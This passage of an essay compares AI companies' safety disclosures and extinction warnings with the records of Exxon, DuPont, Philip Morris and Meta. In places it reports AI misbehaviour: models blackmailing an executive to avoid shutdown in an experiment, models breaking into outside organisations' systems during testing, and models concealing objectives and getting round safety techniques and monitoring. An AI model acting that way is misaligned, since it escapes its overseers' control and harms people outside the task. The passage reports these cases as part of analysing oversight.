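People outside Anthropic would need to see much of the evidence Amodei sees to judge how close the company is to the point where he says it would stop. A company can warn of a danger in general terms while withholding the test results, failures and training methods that would let others measure it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra has had some inside access herself, having helped investigate the Hugging Face incident for METR.

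### What the companies publish

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests its staff ran and some of what went wrong. Anthropic also publishes longer reports on catastrophic risk. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and covers the models the company had on July 15.

In the section on misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, Anthropic's staff argue that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the known misbehaviour would do little harm, and that a severe and general flaw nobody has noticed is very unlikely. They expect monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of the remaining harm. They also list ways they could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company thinks or changing suddenly as they get bigger.

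Mowshowitz picks out several of the report's embarrassing admissions in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including that Anthropic had let its grading systems see much of the models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The company had also trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and had once let agents run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about Anthropic, credits it with disclosing more than it had to.

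OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July and brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can now interpret the incident about as well as the investigators.

Anthropic's disclosures were incomplete at first. In July, after searching about 141,000 test records, it announced that its models had got into the systems of three other organisations. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found a batch it had missed, which led it to a fourth case from January. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as bad. Anthropic published all of this, but it might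 never have found the fourth case if METR had not needed the records.

The company was less frank with Congress. It wrote in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as "evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company later walked this back and that Amodei has agreed it could have handled the letter better. The explanation had some basis, because testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic gave legislators the most reassuring interpretation while its researchers were still studying the incidents.

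### What they leave out

The leading companies now publish very little about how they train their best models. In March 2023 OpenAI released a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size and the hardware, computing power and data used to train it, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever had already written to Musk and others in January 2016, weeks after he helped to found OpenAI, that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought that sharing everything would help recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its dispute with Musk.

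Outsiders also can't study a model that a company has not released. In July, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model, which it called Model 2. It was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The public learned it existed from the August risk report, which SiliconANGLE covered in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company's answer is to show this material to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

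METR's reviews give some idea of how well this works. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but they didn't alter its conclusions.

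The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If that doubt is justified, the report's reassuring results are weak evidence, since more dangerous models might have produced similar ones. An argument based on limited capabilities also stops holding as the models improve, and they are improving very fast.

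The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version got too favourable a view of an important safeguard. The examples might have shown someone how to evade the monitoring, which would be a good reason to withhold them. But leaving them out also made the company look better, and readers learned this only because Anthropic gave METR access and let it publish.

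In November METR published two more assessments, this time after much deeper access. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had already disagreed with the company's reasoning in the equivalent section of the February report, and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone (METR, 2026).

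The other November assessment measured how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw this evidence were very uncertain how to interpret it.

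These redactions are much heavier than those METR reported earlier in the year. In March METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study of misaligned agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that none of them removed anything important to its conclusions without the report noting it. The studies covered different subjects, so the difference doesn't prove that the companies are becoming more secretive. But the public now has the least information about the speed of AI research, which is what most worried Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter.

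Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, because anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly should not want the company to publish a guide to doing AI research faster. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, for three reasons. Companies need details of each other's safety methods to copy them, and they get those details mainly from public documents. Outside scientists, who gain less from speed, could help set standards. People could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

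ExxonMobil hired Neuendorf as an expert, whereas METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model. METR wrote a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but it can do very little of this work without Anthropic's permission. Since October a METR team has had access similar to an employee's, which should help, though Anthropic can still redact what the team publishes.

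### Employees who spoke out

In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, saying that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. *Vox* then reported on company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take them back. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic had also used some non-disparagement agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

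On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems' capabilities and risks, but had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies for four promises: not to forbid criticism about risks, to let people report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

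California's SB 53 later gave some of these employees legal protection for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but not for telling a journalist or an outside evaluator.

Kokotajlo also made a complaint closer to the usual charge against oil companies. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining control over what its researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. He and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote that the company's objections to SB 1047 "do not seem in good faith".

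Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted Meyer to compare Anthropic with Exxon. Coxon had spent three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately".

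If this is true, AI leaders understate their fears in public, as oil companies did. But Mobil used advertorials to question whether people were warming the planet at all, whereas Amodei had publicly acknowledged the danger of AI by signing the extinction statement.

Coxon's claim is also hard to check. Hubinger and Marks both backed him, and Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Neither named an executive who had told journalists one thing and colleagues another. People tend to speak more freely among friends, so a difference in tone may not mean a difference in belief. The Axios journalists had talked to dozens of people inside the companies and found that they sounded increasingly frightened, but still called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

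Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples of negligence, and did not name a project that anyone could shut down. The description is fair, though publishing company documents could have led to a lawsuit. Exxon's memos are good evidence because they contain dates, names and numbers, and the public still has no comparable record of AI executives' private fears.

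A month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared.

The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in after the Hugging Face incident, but that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety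 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both accounts.

Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had stripped of sensitive details and sent to three outside researchers for comment. Without the documents, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was too strict in either case. But evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, and the three researchers dismissed in the other case fear that their dismissal has already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

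### Harms nearer to hand

Leaders of AI companies talk openly about extinction, but that may be because nobody can sue them over it yet. Technology companies have been much less open about harms that are already happening.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the tech industry directly with Exxon and takes many of its examples from Meta. Documents Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 showed that Meta had studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta replied that this referred to girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 other problems the girls who struggled were more likely to say Instagram helped. This was a reasonable correction, but Meta made it only after the leak.

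Four other Meta employees later told Congress that the company had deleted or edited evidence of harm to children using its virtual reality products. They also said its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

Lawyers for American school districts made a more serious allegation in a court filing that became public in November 2025. They said that in 2020 Meta found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and then stopped the project. An employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad". Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because people in such a study know they have given up Facebook and may report feeling better because they expect to. But if Meta was confident in that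 explanation, it could have published the result along with the objection.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, wrote a paper with colleagues about problems with language models, including their biases and energy use. Google asked them to withdraw it or remove their names. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues state as fact that Google fired her, but they are right that the dispute was about the paper.

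*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, and that at least two members of its economics team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI said that it had expanded its economic research under a new chief economist. *Wired* relied mostly on unnamed sources, and no suppressed study has appeared. OpenAI has also published some awkward figures, including an October 2025 estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning.

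A company can also mislead with true results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's researchers accepted a benefit to well-being at a significance threshold of p < 0.1, which means chance alone would produce a result that strong less than one time in ten. When Meta and academics studied possible harm to the 2020 election, they used a stricter test. Votes for Trump fell by 2.6 percent among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers then corrected for having tested many outcomes, which raised the p-value to 0.076, so they did not count the effect. It would have passed at the threshold Meta used for well-being. The correction was good practice, but Meta did not hold the well-being result to the same standard.

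Funding can have a similar effect even if every scientist is honest. A company can find researchers who already hold convenient views, pay for their work and otherwise leave them alone. Those researchers then publish more and get promoted, and their views spread through the field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. It is harder to detect than the API's 1998 plan to recruit and train five new scientists. AI companies also fund outside safety research. In 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on controlling superhuman AI. This money probably does some good, but it is more likely to go to people looking for ways to build such systems safely than to people who think nobody should build them.

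### Beside Exxon's record

| | Exxon and Mobil | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the danger | Accepted in journals, doubted in advertising | Most leaders announce it |
| Who can check the evidence | Any climate scientist, from public measurements | For unreleased models, only people the company lets in |
| What stayed private | That managers had accepted the forecasts and what these meant for oil | Training methods, the best models, much of the evidence on the speed of AI research |
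| Reason given | Staff could use the 1982 primer with outsiders but not hand it out | Misuse and competition |
| Outside review of internal evidence | None known | METR and others, on terms the company agrees to |
| Worried employees | Wrote memos; some testified decades later | Some go public at once |

The second row shows the most important difference. Exxon's secrecy did not stop anyone from studying the climate, because academics had the same physics and could measure the same air. They could have repeated the 1982 projection with a pocket calculator. Bak-Coleman and colleagues ask readers to imagine that only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. A company with an unreleased model is in roughly that position. AI companies have publicly admitted the risk, which Exxon had not done in 1982, but they keep much of the evidence private.

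AI companies may not be hiding anything as clear as Exxon's forecast. Exxon's planners had a formula and a number, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is a personal judgement, and METR's staff remained very uncertain even with privileged access. If the companies published everything, more people could argue about how to interpret the evidence, but they probably still would not have a figure for the chance of extinction.

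School districts allege that Meta, in a case involving more immediate harms, stopped research when the findings were unwelcome. If they are right, Meta's conduct was in one respect worse than Exxon's, because Exxon's scientists kept publishing research that contradicted the company's advertising.

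## Why would a company warn against its own product?

If Meta did stop research because the findings were unwelcome, its motive would be obvious, since companies usually lose money when people learn that a product is harmful. Anthropic's motive is harder to explain. In October 2026 it filed its S-1, the prospectus that a US company publishes before it first sells shares, and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also acknowledged that people inside it share this concern.

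Extinction warnings like this have five main explanations. The leaders of frontier AI companies may believe what they say. They may be advertising how powerful their products are. They may want regulation that shuts out competitors, or they may want to distract people from the harm AI already does. They may also be trying to look responsible, both to the public and to the engineers they hope to hire. Several of these could be true at once, but each leads us to expect something different.

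| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Leaders said the same before they had anything to sell, and people with no stake agree with them |
| Advertising | Warnings get louder when a company needs money, and they dwell on the product's power rather than its faults |
| Regulatory capture | Companies support binding rules that would cost their rivals more than themselves |
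| Distraction | Companies with the worst present harms talk the most about future ones |
| Reputation and recruitment | Companies warn when the public or their staff are restless, and present themselves as the careful ones |

### Sincere belief

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks the cynical explanations are all clearly false. He starts with a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation and so no company to promote. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 percent or higher. Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan gives as 10 to 25 percent, is not unusual compared with those answers, so he doesn't seem to be inflating the danger for investors.

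The survey is imperfect evidence. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about it, and academics also benefit when their field seems important, though far less than someone who owns part of Anthropic.

Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left so that he could speak more freely. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. If warnings were mainly a way to sell AI, LeCun would have more reason to give them than Bengio.

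Several of the leaders were worried years before they had companies. Alexander notes that in July 2017, when Amodei was an employee of OpenAI, he said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which AI companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that he had presented OpenAI's executives with a plan to avert a "catastrophic" race by building a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

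Hedley was recalling this years later, and he may well have taken sides in the quarrels between Amodei and Brockman. But his account is some of the best evidence on Amodei's motives, because Amodei had no public audience to impress at the meeting. The plan also resembles what Amodei asked for in September 2026. The account is also evidence about Brockman, who seems to have had other priorities while working for a company whose founders were warning about extinction.

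Some of the industry's harshest critics accept that the fear is sincere. Karpf (2026) writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings aren't just marketing hype and that "these guys do believe what they are saying", but he doesn't think anyone else should believe them. He argues that most people in AI safety belong to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, and that its members have talked each other into extreme conclusions. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects Jacob Coxon's forecast but values Coxon's resignation post for showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking.

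The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of very clever men whose inventions no one else can understand. He says the myth has worked so well that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this view, arguing over whether the chance of extinction is 1 or 10 percent is a mistake, because the people giving the numbers also decided what the argument would be about.

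Ball is right that journalists often assume that people who build AI can predict its effects. AI companies made the fear of extinction much more famous, but his own examples suggest that they did not invent it. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded.

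### Advertising the product's power

Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, thinks the warnings are about money. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), he argues that stories about escaping agents and the end of civilisation attract press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies cause. Richard Seymour writes more bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their work could wipe out humanity, they mean that it is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

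The timing of the warnings fits this quite well. In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed preliminary papers to sell shares. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes how Anthropic suggested, only days after filing, that the world might benefit from slower AI development. The following Monday, OpenAI predicted that AI would be designing and training its own successors by March 2028, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. OpenAI described this as a goal, so its warning was also close to a sales pitch.

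But these companies almost always need new money, so nearly anything Anthropic or OpenAI publishes will appear within a few months of a funding round. The coincidence in June would be stronger evidence if the companies went quiet between rounds, but Amodei doesn't seem to.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 to risk factors, while SpaceX, which also makes frontier AI models, gave them 38 of more than 250. Companies have a legal duty to list these risks, and shareholders can sue over ones they leave out, so the section may not be the bold advertisement it first appears to be. If an employee has said in public that AI may kill everyone, a careful lawyer would probably put it in the prospectus whether or not it helped sales.

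Much of what Anthropic wrote there is also bad advertising. It told investors that it could lose sight of its own operations as its Claude models write more of its code and do more of its safety research. Its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic accident. A company that wanted to seem powerful would have reason to call its product dangerous, but it would also want to seem in control of it.

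In *AI #193*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a line added in Anthropic's amended S-1, in which the company wrote that it might "imminently" reach its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Mowshowitz calls this a highly scary sentence for a company to put in a prospectus, but an investor could also read it as a promise of very fast growth.

The warnings didn't stop people from buying Anthropic's shares, which rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But the rise doesn't show that the warnings helped. Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, which is a more ordinary reason to want the shares, and the company's first-day value was below the $2 trillion people had originally expected, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026).

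Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He says it is part of the sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends it. The most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a buyer who believes AI can destroy civilisation will readily believe it can answer emails.

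This is plausible as a claim about how investors hear the warnings, but it explains little about why the leaders give them. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI also raises a difficulty. He found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the commercials showed AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. If the companies thought warning of extinction sold subscriptions, we might expect at least a hint of it in their advertisements.

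The journalist Garrison Lovely has raised another problem for the advertising theory. If talk of extinction were good for business, the heads of the richest technology companies should be doing it too, but in late 2024 he found that most of them played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Zuckerberg said such fears were "more hysterical" than valid. Musk was then the only head of a very large technology company who had plainly said that AI might end humanity, although Microsoft's Kevin Scott had signed the 2023 statement.

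The theory's defenders can reply that Microsoft and Amazon already had plenty of customers and a lot to lose from regulation, while a young lab had to persuade investors that it was building something extraordinary. That is fair, but it implies that founders would express less worry in public as their companies got richer. Altman did for a while. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that, after a decade of talking about AI in existential terms, he published a post asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Amodei published an optimistic essay in 2024, but his warnings were most urgent in 2026, when Anthropic had more money than ever.

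### Regulatory capture

Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular cynical explanation. According to this explanation, companies call AI dangerous so that governments will trust a few large firms with it and ban everyone else. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" for this purpose, and The Star reports that LeCun has argued much the same.

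Altman's 2023 proposal to license the most powerful models fits the theory best. OpenAI could easily have afforded the lawyers and tests a licence would require, but a new competitor might not have been able to. Anthropic's support for limits on selling advanced chips to China also fits, since those limits hold back Chinese rivals and do Anthropic little harm.

But the companies have mostly fought the rules that were close to becoming law. California's SB 1047 would have been a good opportunity for regulatory capture. Critics feared that the bill would be hardest on open models, because developers would have trouble controlling how people used a model after downloading it. At the time, Meta gave away its best models, while OpenAI and Google sold access to theirs. The bill could have hurt their rival, yet OpenAI and Google joined Meta in opposing it. Altman then turned against licensing.

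Anthropic has supported more regulation than the others, so the accusation that it wants to keep small companies out is worth taking seriously. But the California law it endorsed in 2025 puts most of its duties on the largest developers, which makes it a strange law to support for that purpose.

Capture can also happen without anyone planning it. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few hands. This might be true even if Amodei is completely honest. Petti's argument is a reason to write safety laws carefully, but it doesn't explain why Amodei gives the warnings.

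In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) examined the posts attacking people who had warned about AI in September. He concludes that industry insiders and political groups, who have their own reasons to want AI left unregulated, were largely responsible for spreading the claim that the warnings are a paid influence campaign. He also accepts that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI and deserve scrutiny. Each side calls the other a front for the industry, and each can point to some industry money, because the companies disagree about regulation.

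### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril calls AI executives' switch from doubt to talk of future harm "radically new" and finds no earlier case. Even the nuclear industry, which has real catastrophes to worry about, always played them down.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and were concerned about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Official lists of AI risks, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, didn't mention the collapse of society. Then Musk and other executives called for a moratorium, which none of them observed, and the extinction statement followed in May. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United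 States. A few months later, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He thinks it more likely that each executive saw how well the story worked than that they secretly agreed to tell it.

He also says that Musk had done this before, by promoting the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules, to stop a high-speed railway in California. The hyperloop is a good example of offering a distant technology in place of a near one, but it didn't stop the railway, which California started building in 2015.

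The European history is more complicated than he suggests. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the call for a moratorium, so they had no promise to break. After the warnings, European legislators kept the AI Act's rules on present harms and added duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had barely covered. The law the companies supposedly wanted to escape therefore became broader. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying important parts of it, but by then its main argument was that European business had too many rules.

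Meta is a bigger problem for the theory. It may have the most to distract people from, including lawsuits over what Instagram does to teenagers, yet its leaders say the least about extinction. Kayser-Bril himself notes that Meta and YouTube defended their products in court in March 2026 by saying the evidence was too weak. It is odd that Meta still casts doubt on the evidence if talking about the future is such an effective replacement.

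OpenAI fits Kayser-Bril's explanation better, because it lobbied against the European "high-risk" label in 2022 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was warning about extinction a year later. But Altman had been giving such warnings since 2015, when he faced no threat from European law.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power, as The Star reports. She could be right even if the companies didn't intend their extinction warnings as a distraction. Anthropic lists several of the same harms in its S-1, along with phishing and malware. In an experiment, people who read about extinction did not become less worried about present harms.

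### Reputation and staff

In June, Marcus called the companies' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". Unlike critics who accuse the companies of boasting about AI's power, he was saying that people already disliked AI and the companies wanted to seem to be on their side.

Anthropic's founders do present the company this way. In a letter in the S-1, they call it a "deeply values-driven organization", founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. An investor who accepts this may conclude that the more dangerous AI is, the more the world needs Anthropic. The timing fits too. Amodei published his call for pacing four days after Coxon resigned, when Anthropic badly needed an answer, though he may already have been writing it.

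Recruitment is probably just as important. Many of the best AI researchers are afraid of what they are building, and a company that dismissed their fears would struggle to hire them. Amodei has said publicly that recruits' concern about safety gives companies a reason to improve. So Anthropic gains something from its warnings even if no customer or investor likes them. Hiring worried researchers would also explain why employees are often as outspoken as their managers, which would be odd if the managers had devised the warnings as marketing.

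Sincere belief would produce nearly the same pattern. People who fear AI start a company, hire others who fear it, and call themselves careful because they are trying to be. Anthropic's reputation for caution has also caused it trouble. In February, President Trump said that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm". The dispute was about how the government may use AI, not about extinction, but a company that only wanted to be liked would probably have avoided it.

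### When sincerity and self-interest agree

Sincere people also plan their publicity. In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which its models, placed in a fictional company, tried to blackmail an executive who was about to shut them down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. Someone who honestly believed that models might act against their makers would want a vivid example, just as doctors who want people to stop smoking show them photographs of damaged lungs. The remark therefore doesn't show that the company was insincere, though a cynic will take it as a confession.

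Real fear can even be a reason to build faster. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this argument against Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Alexander had defended what he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin compares this with a much more nationalistic plan to dominate AI and finds that they amount to the same thing. In both, the reasoning is that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate.

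If Amodei is right, the warning and the business support each other without anyone lying. The more dangerous he thinks AI is, the more important it seems for someone like him to build it first. An oil executive in 1982 could not easily have reasoned this way. Amodei's argument that a careful company makes a difference may be sound, but it also lets him keep his job and his shares, and people are usually less critical of arguments that benefit them.

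This limits what we can conclude from the early warnings, which are Alexander's best evidence. They make it very unlikely that Amodei or Altman invented the fear to sell a product, but they don't explain why either man does or doesn't mention it today. Altman may have softened his warnings after seeing how the models behaved, or he may have noticed that giving them was starting to hurt his business.

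The evidence favours sincere belief as the origin of the warnings, especially at Anthropic. Advertising and reputation probably affect when the companies issue warnings and how they word them. Capture and distraction explain much less, because the companies' lobbying has mostly gone against what capture would predict, and Meta has done nearly the opposite of what distraction would predict.

### Earlier companies that admitted a danger

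Kayser-Bril is right that no industry before AI warned of human extinction. But other companies have admitted that their products were dangerous, or asked governments to regulate them, and we know more about what those companies had to gain.

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and hairspray. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, then spent about a decade disputing the evidence. In 1986 it began supporting international limits, but on March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, still told three senators that the science did not yet justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone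 was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont had much less to lose than it seemed, because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. CFCs were cheap and many companies could make them, while the substitutes were more expensive and needed research that few competitors could match. Customers had no reason to pay more unless a law made them, so once DuPont expected to have substitutes, it had a reason to want the law. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times, and rich countries had almost entirely stopped producing CFCs by 1996. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, which a 2016 agreement set out to reduce.

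DuPont is the most encouraging of the precedents because the company's interest matched the public's. It also shows that a profit motive doesn't make a warning false or a law bad. But DuPont had a substitute to sell its customers, while AI companies have nothing that does the same work without the danger, unless they can make a safe model as capable as an unsafe one.

**Philip Morris**, the maker of Marlboro, acknowledged in 1999 the overwhelming scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. It soon began to support regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the other big cigarette companies opposed. In a 2005 study of the company's internal documents, published in the journal *Tobacco Control*, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found that its bad image was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company hoped regulation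 would make it look legitimate and improve its position in lawsuits.

Philip Morris also had a commercial reason to support the bill. It sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, so restrictions on advertising and new products would make it harder for others to catch up. Rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Congress passed it in 2009, with the support of leading health groups. The law let the FDA regulate what goes into cigarettes, but not ban them or require zero nicotine. In 2015 Philip Morris joined two competitors in suing the agency over its rules for new labels.

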